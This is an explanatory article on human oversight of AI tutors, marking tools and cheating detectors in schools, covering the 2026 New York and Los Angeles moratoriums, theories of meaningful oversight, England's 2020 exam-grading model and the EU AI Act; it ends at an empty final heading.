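# Human oversight of AI in school teaching and assessment, and unequal access to it

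## AI tutors, marking tools and detectors in schools

Schools use artificial intelligence (AI) to tutor pupils, mark their work and look for signs of cheating. Most current tools use a large language model (LLM), an AI model that is trained on large amounts of text and can write and analyse language. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are the best-known examples. LLMs make mistakes, and a school's decisions can affect a child for years, so nearly every official guideline on AI in education asks for human oversight, meaning that people monitor the system and can correct, override or stop it. That person is usually a class teacher with thirty pupils and many essays to mark. How much the teacher's check achieves depends on the tool, how its output is used and the school's resources. A school without reliable electricity, internet, devices or trained staff may have no AI, or may have AI that nobody there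 can supervise.

### What goes in, what comes out and who acts on it

A pupil using an AI tutor types or speaks a question or an attempted answer. The software usually adds lesson material and hidden instructions from the developer, such as to give hints and hold back the solution. The tutor replies with a hint, an explanation or another question, and the pupil acts on it at once, usually before any adult has read it. *Mayor Mamdani and Chancellor Samuels Put Students First* (NYC Mayor's Office, 2026) briefly describes two such tools that New York City is trying out in some high schools this year. Edia coaches pupils through mathematics step by step and prompts them to explain their reasoning, while Quill has them read a text closely and support claims with evidence from it. Older tutoring software followed scripts written in advance. An LLM composes each reply on the spot, which makes the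 conversation far more flexible but also means that nobody could have checked the reply beforehand.

With a marking tool, the input is the pupil's finished work, the question and a mark scheme. The output is a proposed mark, written feedback or both, and it normally goes to the teacher, who can accept it, change it or throw it away before the pupil sees anything. (Some schools let the feedback go straight to the pupil, and then the tool is closer to a tutor.)

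An AI detector is software that estimates whether an AI wrote a text and returns a percentage or a flag. Detectors typically use statistical features of the wording, such as how predictable each word is from the ones before it. They have no record of the pupil writing the text. A teacher acts on the result, and a head of year or a disciplinary panel may also act on it later.

How easily a teacher can catch an error depends on the tool. Pupils see an AI tutor's errors before the teacher does, and the teacher may never learn of them. With a marking tool, the teacher sees both the essay and the mark, and can at least compare the two. The teacher also sees a detector's result alongside the text, but the text alone rarely settles who wrote it, so the teacher has to find other evidence.

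### How an LLM marks an essay

A rubric is a table of criteria, such as argument or use of evidence, with a short description of the work expected at each level. To mark an essay, the software gives an LLM a prompt containing the question, the rubric, the pupil's text and sometimes a few marked examples, with an instruction such as "give 0 to 6 for each criterion, with a reason". The LLM continues this text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token, given all the text so far, and picks one, usually with some randomness. It generates the mark and the reason in the same way. Many current models write out some working first, but they generate that in the same way too. Two runs on the same essay can therefore give different marks, and a sensible-sounding reason may not be what produced the mark.

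Automated essay scoring is decades older than this. To build one of the older engines, developers collect a large set of scripts, often several hundred answers to a single question, each with a mark from a human. Software turns every script into numbers, such as its length, its range of vocabulary and its rate of errors. A statistical model then finds the weights that best reproduce the human marks. In the simplest version:

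predicted mark = w₀ + w₁ × length + w₂ × vocabulary range + w₃ × error rate + …

The engine applies those weights to new scripts and gives the same essay the same mark every time. An engine fitted to one question may not be useful for another until somebody collects scripts for that question.

That requirement is a nuisance, but it helps oversight. The developers of an older engine must have human marks before they can start, so they can hold some back and measure how often the engine and the humans disagree. An LLM needs only the rubric, so a teacher can write a question one evening and have thirty marked essays the next morning, even if nobody has ever compared the model's marks with a person's on that task. Developers can train an LLM further on marked scripts, and an exam board can test one against its own markers before using it, but neither has to.

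### One pupil's week

Teachers assess pupils for two broad purposes. Summative assessment, such as an end-of-year examination, counts towards a grade, certificate or progression decision. Formative assessment, such as commenting on a draft that the pupil will rewrite, aims to guide the pupil during learning and does not count towards a grade. The distinction matters legally in some places and is a reasonable first guide to how much harm an error can do, but it is less clear in practice.

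Ruth, an invented pupil, is fourteen and goes to a school that uses AI tutors, marking tools and detectors. On Monday she practises algebra with an AI tutor, which explains one step wrongly, and she learns it that way. The tutor also sends her teacher a summary showing that Ruth needed a lot of hints, and the teacher moves her to a slower group for the next fortnight. This small, reversible placement decision is based on a log that the teacher has no time to read in full.

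On Tuesday a marking tool comments on a draft of a student's history essay and advises her to cut a paragraph that her teacher would have kept. She cuts it and hands in the final version on Wednesday, when it counts towards her term grade. The tool proposes 13 out of 20, and the teacher reads the essay with that mark already on the screen and records a 13. The AI affected her mark on both days, but the teacher was involved only on Wednesday.

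On Thursday Ruth submits English coursework from home, and a detector rates it 80% likely to be AI-written. Her teacher can ignore the figure, ask her how she wrote the piece, or report her. Only reporting her is a formal accusation, but Ruth may well feel accused even if the teacher asks in a friendly way.

On Friday, Ruth takes an algebra test on paper. She loses two marks on the step that her AI tutor got wrong, and her school uses the test to choose next term's top set. Because people write and mark the test, nobody would think to look for an AI error in her result.

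### The restrictions in New York and Los Angeles

Some school systems have barred students from using these tools, at least for now. On 2 September 2026, New York City announced a ban on student use of generative AI (AI that creates text, images or other content, including LLMs) in its elementary and middle schools. A moratorium for all students in Los Angeles became public the same day. These are the two largest school districts in the United States. In the Education Week article *AI Is Working Its Way Into Everything*, Klein (2026) traced both policies to parents' concern about technology in schools.

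New York's moratorium lasts for the 2026–27 school year. The NYC Mayor's Office says it affects nearly 600,000 children, two-thirds of enrolment, from classes for two-year-olds up to 8th grade (about age fourteen). High schools may apply to join five pilots, including Edia and Quill, which are limited to 50,000 pupils citywide. A trained educator directly supervises all use in the pilots. Every high-school pupil gets two 45-minute lessons about AI. The city makes exceptions for assistive technology for pupils with disabilities, for pupils learning English, and for career courses such as computer science.

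Teachers may still use AI to plan lessons. But New York City Public Schools' *A Note from Chancellor Samuels*, the district's own account of the policy, rules out AI for grading, monitoring behaviour and "placement, promotion, graduation, and other decisions about students". This is arguably the more drastic part for human oversight, because guidelines usually let AI propose a decision as long as a person makes it, whereas New York bars even the proposal. The wording seems to cover cheating accusations based on a detector, although the policy does not mention detectors. The policy also does not define grading, so it is unclear whether a teacher may use AI to comment on an ungraded draft.

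Los Angeles restricted AI use across a wider range of ages, with a moratorium covering every grade, but was less strict with staff, who can still use AI on district devices, according to Blume (2026), in *LAUSD Adopts Moratorium on Student AI Use*. Senior administrators imposed the moratorium on their own authority, and members of the elected school board learned of it at a committee meeting. One of them, Kelly Gonez, had believed that the previous year's policy was still in force. That policy allowed students aged 13 and over to use AI with supervision after completing a lesson on "digital citizenship", according to Dale (2026), in *LAUSD students barred from AI use in a surprise to school board*. Dale reported that the moratorium affected an estimated 378,000 students. Gonez and another board member, Nick Melvoin, did not object to the moratorium itself, but Melvoin was uneasy that the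 board had not made such a major decision.

Both cities' positions have shifted. Los Angeles blocked ChatGPT in December 2022 and New York followed in January 2023. *America's Two Largest School Districts Impose AI Moratoriums* (Mills Rodrigo, 2026) reports that by May 2023 New York's chancellor was ready to "embrace" it, and that by August Los Angeles was considering a looser rule. In March 2026 New York issued "traffic light" guidance, described in *NYC public schools to ban AI for teaching students below 9th grade* (Gould, 2026). The guidance put AI decisions on grades, discipline and special education plans in the red category, and nearly everything pupils might do with AI in yellow, meaning caution. Critics called the yellow category vague, thousands of parents petitioned for a moratorium, and one coalition of campaigners wanted a two-year pause. Fortune (2026) reported that the schools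 chancellor, Kamar Samuels, later conceded that the March policy had "missed the mark". The city replaced it after five months.

Districts may not be able to do what these policies say. Victor Lee, who studies AI in education at Stanford University, told Klein that switching generative AI off for whole schools is very difficult and maybe impossible, because it is now built into so many other products. Canva and PowerPoint have generative features, as do some translation and read-aloud tools that pupils with particular needs rely on. Google Search puts an AI summary above its results by default. Los Angeles tells pupils not to interact with the summary, but they can still read it. Lee expects that a "ban" will in practice mean turning off chatbots and tools that write the essay or solve the problem. Kelly Clancy, a New York parent who leads a campaign group, thinks the difficulty is a poor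 excuse for not trying, and argues that restrictions push companies to remove the worst features. Both may be right, but Lee's point is a problem for teachers under any policy, because they cannot supervise pupils' use of AI features they do not know about.

Both restrictions outlasted the first weeks of term. The Los Angeles rules were still in place on 9 October, when LAist's *Should LAUSD restrict generative AI?* (2026) reported mixed reactions from experts and students. New York's policy remained in force in late November. A coalition of students, parents, educators and others will send New York its recommendations in April 2027, and a Los Angeles board committee must report by the end of the school year, according to the trade publication K-12 Dive. K-12 Dive also notes an August 2026 letter in which the US Department of Education left decisions about limiting devices to local authorities.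 More reversals would not be surprising.

### The OECD's case for use

Mayor Zohran Mamdani explained New York's pause at a press conference by saying, "I have yet to see a study showing that AI is beneficial" for elementary and middle school pupils, excluding research sponsored by the companies themselves (NYC Mayor's Office transcript, 2026). Axios' *AI backlash comes to the classroom* (2026) described the research as mixed, with some studies finding that personalised AI tutors improve learning and others linking AI-assisted essay writing to weaker critical thinking.

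The best-known official case for using the technology is *Digital Education Outlook 2026*, published earlier in the year by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy countries. The report argues that generative AI can support learning when clear teaching principles guide its use (OECD, 2026). This condition matters because general-purpose chatbots tend to improve the work that pupils hand in, but in several studies the advantage vanished or reversed in exams without AI. Gains tended to last when the tools were designed for teaching or used with a definite teaching purpose.

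The Outlook's leading example is a field experiment in Türkiye with GPT-4, an LLM from OpenAI. According to the OECD's editorial, access to the model raised pupils' performance by 48% with the standard interface and by 127% with a version built for tutoring. Once they lost access, pupils performed 17% worse. The editorial does not break down this last figure by version, which is a limitation because it concludes that the tool's design makes the difference.

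Some of its other evidence is about adults using AI. With AI, secondary science teachers in England spent 31% less time planning lessons and resources, and when inexperienced human tutors had AI support, their students' pass rates rose by nine percentage points. Results like these do not count against a ban on student use, because both cities still allow lesson planning with AI.

The OECD and New York take fairly similar positions on AI in teaching. The OECD recommends that pupils build skills first without generative AI, then with educational tools, and only then with general-purpose ones. New York keeps generative AI out of the lower grades and allows a few supervised tools in high school. They differ on what to do while the evidence is thin. The OECD wants governments to pay for better tools, develop them with teachers and test them, while New York has stopped most student use until it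 has studied the effects.

A pause at school does not stop pupils using AI elsewhere, and the OECD observes that much generative AI use already happens outside institutions' control. Dale reports that the Los Angeles district cannot stop pupils doing schoolwork with AI on a personal device unless they sign in with a school account. Under the moratorium, then, a pupil's access to AI depends on what the family owns, and no teacher supervises its use.

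## What makes human oversight meaningful

Human oversight of AI is meaningful when the overseer has the power, knowledge, time and motivation to find errors and change the outcome. Making a teacher responsible for an AI system does not ensure that she can catch its mistakes. Oversight is nominal when a person signs off on the system's output but would rarely change it, as when a teacher clicks "approve" under a list of AI marks and would have done so whatever the marks were.

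School records rarely show whether oversight is meaningful. A teacher who accepts all thirty marks may have read every essay and agreed, or may have approved the marks without checking. The surest way to find out is to include some wrong marks and see whether she corrects them, as some experiments do. Organisations can also misjudge their own oversight. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, spoke with 30 employers about automated recruitment between March 2025 and January 2026. It concluded that many were probably relying on automated decisions without meaningful human involvement, and that employers did not realise this, according to Chambers' *What does the ICO's warning against automated decision-making mean for AI recruitment*.

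### The four conditions

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) give a more exact definition in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*. They write "effective" and treat "meaningful" as a synonym. They take the purpose of oversight to be mainly reducing risk, and argue that an overseer is effective if and only if she has causal power, epistemic access, self-control and fitting intentions. To see how oversight fails when any one of these is missing, take the history essay for which a marking tool gave Ruth, the invented pupil, 13 out of 20, and suppose that it deserved 16.

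Causal power is the ability to make a relevant difference to the system or its effects. Ruth's teacher has it if she can change the mark of 13 before it counts. Suppose she reads the essay carefully, sees that it deserves 16 and wants to correct the mark, but the software only lets her press "query", and queries go to an inbox that nobody opens. Sterz and colleagues call an option like this a pseudo-option. She would still have causal power if the procedure were tedious but did change the mark.

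Epistemic access means that overseers have "sufficient knowledge of their decision situation". The teacher has to know enough about the history, the mark scheme and the tool to recognise a bad mark, and she has to know what she can do about it. She does not need to understand an LLM in detail. Suppose a geography teacher is covering for a sick colleague and can change any mark, but does not recognise the essay's best point. She accepts the 13 in good faith. A history specialist could make the same mistake if she did not know what text the tool had received. For example, if the scanner had dropped Ruth's last page, the tool's comments on the missing conclusion would look sensible.

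Self-control here means that the overseer can choose any of the actions open to her and carry it out, which takes attention and a reasonably clear head. A history teacher who starts marking at midnight after a parents' evening may know the period well and have the authority to change marks, yet finish Ruth's essay without taking it in. The work itself can also cause inattention. Sterz and colleagues give the example of overseeing a fleet of autonomous vehicles, which may be so uneventful that an ordinary person's mind wanders. Checking a marking tool that is nearly always right is probably similar. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output when one's own check would have shown it to be wrong, is especially likely with reliable systems, because it is rational to focus on other things.

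The overseer also has to want to do the job properly. A teacher without fitting intentions might see that Ruth deserves 16 but leave the mark at 13, because her school makes her justify in writing every mark she changes but none that she accepts. Or she might correct only the marks that are too low, since good results reflect well on her. That would be a role conflict, because she is supposed to catch errors but has another goal that some of them serve.

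Time is not on the list because Sterz and colleagues treat time pressure as something that weakens the other conditions, especially knowledge. It can also remove power, if the deadline for changing a mark passes before the teacher gets to it. Effectiveness is a matter of degree, and an overseer counts as effective if they are effective enough for the context. Sterz and colleagues deliberately leave open how much is enough, so a head teacher cannot use the definition to decide how many minutes to allow per essay. A quick look may be enough for a practice quiz but not for a mark that counts towards a certificate.

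In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) asked four groups of three people with expertise in psychology or computer science to check an AI's marking of university-level tests. The participants had 20 minutes for 82 answers, or about 15 seconds each. Many tried to check everything and found this ineffective and frustrating. They felt better about looking for the AI's weaknesses or concentrating on borderline cases. The exercise was small and collected opinions, so it cannot show which approach catches more errors, but it suggests that an overseer's motivation depends partly on how others set up the task.

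### Review, monitoring and institutional oversight

People can oversee an AI system more or less closely. In the closest form, a person checks every mark or comment before it takes effect. This gives the school its best chance of catching an individual error, such as the wrong mark on Ruth's essay. But each essay adds to the work, and an AI tutor would be close to useless if pupils had to wait for a teacher to approve each hint.

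With monitoring, the system runs by itself while a person checks samples, summaries or alerts and can step in. A teacher who reads ten tutoring conversations a week might notice that the tutor keeps explaining negative numbers badly, and stop her class using it. She would probably miss a single wrong step taught to one student. What she notices also depends on how the conversations are chosen. If software flags them for her, she sees only the kinds of problem it can detect.

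A school, district or ministry exercises institutional oversight when it decides whether to buy a tool, what evidence to ask the supplier for, how staff may use it, and whether to keep it after an audit. New York's ban on AI grading is an example. An institution can protect every pupil from a bad tool at once, which no teacher can do. But institutions mostly judge a tool by its average performance, and a tool that does well on average can still give an individual pupil the wrong mark.

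Each form of oversight is weaker without the others. If thirty teachers correct the same error and nobody collects their corrections, the tool keeps making it. Viberg, Cukurova and colleagues (2026) report in *Protecting and Promoting Human Agency in Education* that education researchers who met in Germany in June 2025 agreed that no single form of oversight is sufficient. The researchers also saw drawbacks to oversight, since close monitoring can mean collecting a lot of data about pupils and can leave teachers and learners with less freedom. Institutions under pressure to save money may gradually move towards full automation anyway. Viberg and colleagues add that automating some tasks with no human check could benefit teachers and pupils, if teachers spend the time they save on something better, such as helping pupils to use their feedback.

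### Transparency, appeals, consultation and presence

Transparency is one of several safeguards that are easy to confuse with oversight. A school can publish exactly which AI tools it uses and how they work without anyone checking what they produce. Transparency may better inform an overseer, but even that is uncertain. Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, cites experiments in which explanations made people trust an algorithm's recommendations more, even when the recommendations were wrong. The written reason beside an AI mark is this kind of explanation.

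An appeal comes after the decision, when some of the harm may already have happened, and only if somebody asks for it. Green points out that many people lack the means or the knowledge to ask. Ruth does not know that she lost marks in Friday's test because of her AI tutor, so it would not occur to her to appeal. Whoever hears an appeal may well exercise meaningful oversight of that one decision, but a right of appeal does not make anybody responsible for monitoring the tool.

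Consultation may improve a plan, but answering a questionnaire about it does not give a teacher the power to stop a wrong grade months later.

A teacher in a room of thirty pupils, each using an AI tutor, can see who is off task, but she is unlikely to notice a wrong explanation unless she reads the conversations. The direct supervision in New York's high-school pilots could mean reading the conversations or only walking between the desks.

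### Meaningful human control

The philosophers Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) argue that a person can be "in the loop" and still control nothing that matters, for instance if the job is to press a button whenever a light comes on. Their paper, *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, is mainly about weapons that select their own targets, but they meant their theory to apply more widely. They propose two necessary conditions for meaningful control, tracking and tracing.

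Tracking means that the system responds to the relevant human reasons and the facts they depend on, so it would behave differently if those reasons or facts were different. Tracking failed in an image classifier that seemed to tell wolves from huskies but was detecting snow in the background. It would have classified a husky in the snow as a wolf. A marking tool could go wrong in the same way. If long essays in its training data usually earned high marks, it might reward length, and so agree with teachers on most essays but give a short, excellent one too low a mark.

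Tracing requires at least one person, among those who design or use the system, who understands both what it can do and that others may hold them to account for its effects. This requirement is not met when these two kinds of understanding are split between different people. In the military example, programmers know a weapon's limits but assume that commanders will take responsibility for its use, while the commanders accept responsibility but overestimate the weapon. The same could happen in a school if a software company knows that its tool marks poetry badly but expects teachers to check the marks, and a teacher knows that she is responsible for the marks but thinks the tool is good at poetry.

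Sterz and colleagues ask whether a particular overseer can do the job, whereas Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven ask whether the whole system of people and machines responds to human reasons. Control in their sense does not require anyone to approve each output. Spelling-quiz software could mark a thousand quizzes overnight and still be under meaningful human control if the school understands it well, uses it only for tasks it handles reliably, and takes responsibility for the results.

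Their account is more permissive about motives, because they accept that a system can be under meaningful control and still serve bad ends. On their account, a head teacher who knowingly picks a harsh marking tool to keep certain pupils out of the top set has that tool under control. For Sterz and colleagues, this oversight fails because the head teacher's intentions do not fit the role.

### Three difficult cases

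A teacher who approves 160 AI marks in 40 minutes spends 15 seconds on each, about the same pace as in the workshops that Faas and colleagues ran. That may be enough for one-word answers in a vocabulary test. For essays it is nominal oversight, however expert and well-meaning she is, because she can read only a few lines of each. She could use the 40 minutes better by reading ten essays for four minutes each. She would then learn something about how well the tool marks, and could reject the whole batch if it did badly. This kind of monitoring might be meaningful, but the school should not then tell the other 150 pupils that a teacher had reviewed their marks.

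Another teacher notices a wrong grade but has no authority to change it, so whether there is any oversight depends on whom she can tell. If her head of department can correct the grade and does so before it counts, they provide oversight together, because she noticed the error and the head had the authority to fix it. If her report goes only to the supplier, a fix in next year's version may help future pupils, but it will not correct this pupil's grade.

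The third teacher changes marks often and makes them worse. On paper she looks like a model overseer. Some official guidance even treats frequent agreement with an algorithm as a warning sign that the human is not really deciding, as Green notes. But suppose that the tool gets 20 of 160 marks wrong, and that she changes 30. Eight of those were wrong, and she corrects them. The other 22 were right, and she makes them wrong. The number of wrong marks is now:

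20 − 8 + 22 = 34

A colleague who changes only five marks, correcting an error each time, would leave 15 errors. A school that counts changes without checking whether they improved the marks will therefore reward the teacher who made them worse. For essays, checking would take several independent opinions, because good markers disagree. The teacher who made the marks worse has plenty of power, but she probably lacks knowledge, or perhaps fitting intentions if she is helping her favourites. She changes too many marks for her oversight to be nominal, but it is not meaningful either.

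### England's exam grades in 2020

In March 2020 the government cancelled that summer's school exams in England because of the pandemic. These included A levels, which most pupils take at eighteen and which decide many university places. For each pupil and subject, teachers instead sent the exam boards the grade the pupil would most likely have achieved and the pupil's rank within the school. The exam boards then standardised the grades with a model designed by Ofqual, the exam regulator. Ofqual (2020) stressed in its privacy impact statement that the model involved no artificial intelligence, but the model raises the same questions about oversight as AI does.

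For most schools, the model predicted how many pupils would receive each grade in a subject. It based this on the school's results in earlier years, adjusted for how well the current pupils had done in previous exams or tests. It then assigned the grades in the order that teachers had ranked their pupils. If it predicted three top grades, the three highest-ranked pupils received them, whatever grades their teachers had proposed.

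Ofqual had a serious reason to adjust teachers' grades. They would have raised the share of A-level results at A*, the highest grade, from 7.7% in 2019 to 13.9%, and some schools had been more generous than others, according to Ofqual's executive summary. No statistical model was reliable where a school had few pupils in a subject, so Ofqual gave the teachers' grades more weight there or left them unchanged. About 71% of schools and colleges received the full statistical adjustment in A-level mathematics, but only 3% did in music. Of 718,276 A-level grades, 39.1% were lower than the teachers had proposed, 58.7% were the same and 2.2% were higher. The full results are in Ofqual's interim report, *Awarding GCSE, AS, A level, advanced extension awards and extended project qualifications* (2020). The other three UK nations took broadly similar approaches, according to the Office for Statistics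 Regulation's *Ensuring statistical models command public confidence*.

European data protection law, which then applied in the UK, restricts significant decisions based solely on automated processing. Ofqual argued that this restriction did not cover the grades, because teachers had supplied grades and rank orders and exam-board officers would review the outcomes before signing them off. The ICO repeated Ofqual's position in a statement without endorsing it, and said it would keep monitoring the situation (Computer Weekly, *ICO acknowledges GDPR concerns over A-level results scandal*, 2020).

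The teachers did have real influence, since the model never changed their rank order. But they had it only before the model ran, and none of them could look at a calculated grade and correct it before results day. They supplied the model's inputs but did not oversee its outputs. The fact that 58.7% of the grades matched the teachers' proposals is weak evidence of oversight, because in large subjects a teacher's grade stood only if it happened to agree with the model's.

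Exam-board officers had more power, because they could reject results or order further checks. They mainly checked whether results for whole subjects, and for individual schools where something seemed odd, were too generous or too severe compared with previous years. This monitoring may have been competent, but it was a poor way to find an outstanding pupil at a school with weak past results, because her lowered grade would have looked normal for that school.

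The other safeguards did not make up for this. Schools could appeal if they thought an exam board had applied the model incorrectly, but this did not help pupils who got the wrong grade from a correctly applied model. Ofqual had also held a consultation, in which 89% of respondents agreed with the model's aims.

Oversight changed the outcome only when those in charge intervened, and by then thousands of students had missed out on the university places they wanted, Computer Weekly reported. A decision on 17 August gave pupils their teachers' grades unless the model's grade was higher, and Ofqual then withdrew guidance such as its *Letter to Heads of Centre* (2020). In its *Annual Report and Accounts 2020 to 2021*, Ofqual conceded that its approach "did not command public confidence". The reversal also brought back the generous and uneven grades that the model was meant to prevent.

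### Green's case against oversight rules

Ofqual pointed to human involvement to show that its grades were not solely automated, although the humans involved could do little about an individual pupil's result. The year after, Green argued that rules requiring human oversight often help institutions justify flawed algorithms and then leave the overseer to take the blame. Each of the argument's four premises has a reasonable reply.

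Green argues that governments treat human oversight as what makes a risky algorithm acceptable. Of the 41 policy documents surveyed, 20 restricted solely automated decisions, 14 emphasised human discretion and seven asked for "meaningful" human involvement, which none of them defined precisely. Oversight is arguably seldom the only safeguard, and Green acknowledges that several of the policies also require tests of an algorithm's accuracy and fairness. These tests only partly answer Green's concern, because no policy in the survey required anyone to test beforehand whether people could oversee the algorithm.

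Green's next premise is that people generally cannot oversee algorithms effectively. Police in London judged matches from a live facial recognition system to be correct three times as often as they were. Judges in several parts of the United States overruled risk scores, but often to detain defendants whom the algorithm's recommendation would have released, and they were often harsher on Black defendants than on white defendants with the same score. Training reduces automation bias but does not eliminate it. Green also sees a deeper problem in that agencies adopt algorithms because they predict better than the staff, and then ask the same staff to check the predictions.

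Sterz and colleagues dispute this premise. They describe the evidence as mixed, since people have caught machine errors in some studies and researchers know something about what helps. Even Green cites child-welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, who overrode many of a risk tool's mistakes. Both works mention having people form their own judgement before they see the algorithm's. Teachers may also be better placed than judges to catch errors, because a teacher can mark the essay herself, while a judge can only guess whether a defendant will reoffend. But schools usually want marking tools to save time, and a teacher saves none if she marks every essay before looking at the AI's mark.

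Green also argues that if oversight does not remove an algorithm's faults, requiring it creates a false sense of security and leads agencies to adopt tools they should reject. The main example is *State v. Loomis*, in which the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges use a risk score in sentencing as long as they kept their discretion. The court upheld the sentence partly because it would have been the same without the score. Green finds this reasoning circular. If the score is not allowed to change any sentence, there is no reason to use it, and if it is allowed to, the judge's discretion has not dealt with its errors.

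The weak point in Green's argument is its claim about what agencies would have done without an oversight rule. Green gives examples but does not measure how often such a rule decides whether an agency uses a tool, and without the rule some agencies might use the same tool with nobody checking it. Human oversight also does not always reassure the public, as Ofqual discovered. Still, the outcry in England came after the results, and talk of human involvement had already helped the model reach that stage.

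Green's last premise is that oversight rules shift blame from companies and leaders to frontline staff. After a false facial recognition match led Detroit police to arrest an innocent Black man, the companies behind the system and the police chief all blamed the officers who had used it. The chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. A school could easily blame a teacher in the same way for approving inaccurate AI marks.

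The four conditions give that teacher a defence. Sterz and colleagues argue that causal power, epistemic access and self-control together make a person morally responsible for an outcome. A teacher who could not change the mark, or had no chance of spotting the error, was therefore not responsible for it, whatever her job description, but one who saw the error and left it uncorrected when she could easily have fixed it was. Sterz and colleagues also allow several people to share responsibility, including whoever decided to use the system. This is a good answer in principle, but it will not stop an institution from looking for somebody to blame.

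Green proposes putting the burden of proof on the institution, not leaving algorithms in schools or courts to run unchecked. Before adopting an algorithm for important decisions, an agency would have to justify it in writing, with evidence that people can oversee it in the way proposed, and then win approval from the public or an elected body. Some uses would be unacceptable even with perfect oversight. One objection is that institutions are made up of people too, and a committee can be as rushed or as keen on a new tool as any teacher. Another is that approval in advance cannot catch the mistake on Ruth's essay, so somebody still has to read it.

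Green argues that how much a person should do depends on how far the decision needs individual judgement and how trustworthy the algorithm is. A vocabulary quiz needs little judgement, so a well-tested tool could mark it almost alone. An accusation of cheating needs a lot, and under Green's scheme people alone would make the decision if the detector is unreliable. Essay marking also needs judgement, so schools would use even a trustworthy tool only if trials showed that teachers marked better with it. Few schools could run such a trial themselves, so exam boards, districts and ministries would probably have to do it.

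## What laws and official guidance require

Green wanted institutions to show, before adopting an algorithm, that people could oversee it. The European Union's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, partly meets this demand, but it puts much of the burden on the provider, who develops a system and puts it on the market, rather than on the deployer, the organisation that uses it, such as a school. The Act places its strictest duties short of a ban on high-risk systems, and several of the high-risk categories concern education. Data protection law also limits significant decisions in which no human takes a real part. England's exam regulator does not allow AI to be the only marker, and most of the rest is advice.

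A teacher's involvement has different legal effects under these rules. In the EU, a high-risk marking tool stays high-risk when a teacher checks its marks, because that check is one of the requirements for high-risk tools. Under data protection law and England's exam rules, human involvement can exempt a decision from the restrictions on full automation, so institutions have a reason to describe a teacher as "involved" even when she did very little.

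### Education in the AI Act

Annex III of the Act lists high-risk uses by area. Point 3, on education and vocational training, has four entries:

- (a) determining access or admission to schools, courses and programmes, or assigning people to them
- (b) evaluating learning outcomes
- (c) assessing the level of education that somebody will receive or be able to access
- (d) monitoring students and detecting prohibited behaviour during tests

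The entries apply at every level from early childhood to adult education, in public and private institutions. For anything more precise, schools and suppliers depend on the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), which came out on 19 May. The guidelines are not binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The consultation on them closed on 23 July. A compliance company's guide, Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act high risk classification 2026*, reports that the Commission promised a final version by the end of the year, while the amended Act requires one by August 2027. None seems to have appeared by early December. The draft's examples include these:

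| Entry | High-risk | Not high-risk |
|---|---|---|
| (a) Admission | Software that scores applications; a system that assigns pupils to schools by address and family circumstances | A chatbot that answers general questions about admission; a tool that sorts application files |
| (b) Learning outcomes | A tool that proposes grades for tests, quizzes or exams that count towards a final result | A pronunciation app whose feedback only the learner uses; a tool that looks for ambiguous wording in an exam paper |
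| (c) Level of education | A tool that recommends beginner, intermediate or advanced classes; a classifier for special education placements | A tool that suggests courses to students from interests they enter themselves |
| (d) Behaviour in tests | Exam monitoring through facial recognition, keystrokes or the screen | A plagiarism check on homework |

Some of the tools in the last column fall within an entry but are exempt. The exemption covers systems that only perform a narrow procedural task, improve work a human has already finished, look for patterns in past decisions, or prepare for an assessment. The tool that looks for ambiguous exam questions, for instance, improves finished work. The exemption does not cover systems that profile people. Profiling means automatically processing personal data to evaluate someone, for example to predict how they will do in a course, and the Commission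 expects education systems to do this often.

One of the exemptions is hard to reconcile with that. In the Commission's example, a person supervising an online test suspects a student of cheating and uses an AI system to confirm or rule it out. The system compares her keystrokes and mouse movements with known patterns of cheating and produces a report. The Commission treats this as improving a human activity that was already complete. But a suspicion is hardly a completed activity, and using a student's typing to judge whether she is cheating looks a lot like profiling. A report that supports the suspicion is also likely to make it feel like a finding.

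Elsewhere the draft is stricter about human involvement. A provider cannot make a system low-risk just by requiring a human to take part. For example, the Commission counts a placement tool as high-risk even when teachers can override its recommendations, because a badly designed one could put students in the wrong class and harm their prospects for years.

### What providers build in and what schools do

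Article 14 of the Act requires providers to design and build high-risk systems, including their screens and controls, so that people can effectively oversee them while they are in use, according to INNOQ's *Article 14*, an annotated copy of the law. Providers must also supply each system in a form that gives overseers certain abilities, "as appropriate and proportionate". The European Commission's *Article 14* lists these as understanding the system's capacities and limits well enough to notice when it malfunctions, staying aware of automation bias, interpreting the output correctly, disregarding, overriding or reversing the output, and stopping the system.

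For a marking tool, this might mean telling schools plainly that it marks poetry badly, and letting the teacher replace a mark before it counts. The online guide *EU AI Act human oversight* describes how a control can formally exist but still fail. A provider may write explanations that assume knowledge the overseer lacks, or may offer an override that needs somebody else's approval. If the software only lets Ruth's teacher send a query to an inbox that nobody opens, the teacher does not have the override that Article 14 calls for.

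Article 26 sets out the duties of the deployer, in this case the school. The school must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and give them the support they need. Adding the checking of AI marks to every staff member's job description would not be enough. The school must also follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system, report serious problems, and keep the automatic logs it controls for at least six months. It must tell people when it uses a high-risk system to make, or help make, decisions about them.

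The two articles cover power and knowledge well, two of the four conditions that Sterz and colleagues propose. Training and awareness of automation bias help with the third, self-control. Neither article deals directly with the fourth, motivation, so a school could still require teachers to justify their decision only when they change the AI's mark. The articles also don't require that teachers have enough time, unless "support" includes it. A teacher with 15 seconds per essay could reasonably argue that it does, but the law sets no minimum time that she could cite.

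Automation bias is also the only cognitive bias the Act names. A teacher who sees a proposed mark of 13 before reading the essay may also be subject to anchoring, in which a number seen first influences later judgement. Even if she knows about automation bias and reads the whole essay conscientiously, she could still give a mark closer to 13 than she would have given alone. The split between the two articles makes this harder to fix. The provider has to enable the overseer to stay aware of automation bias, perhaps with a warning on the screen, but the causes lie largely in the school, in the teacher's workload and in what happens to her if she disagrees with the system.

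The Act demands much less of the people in charge of AI that is not high-risk, which includes most AI tutors. Article 4 originally required providers and deployers to ensure, as best they could, that their staff had sufficient AI literacy. A 2026 amendment requires them only to support the development of AI literacy and specifies that nobody has to guarantee any particular level, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*. A school might well comply by running one decent training session on its AI tutor.

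### The ban on inferring emotions, and the dates

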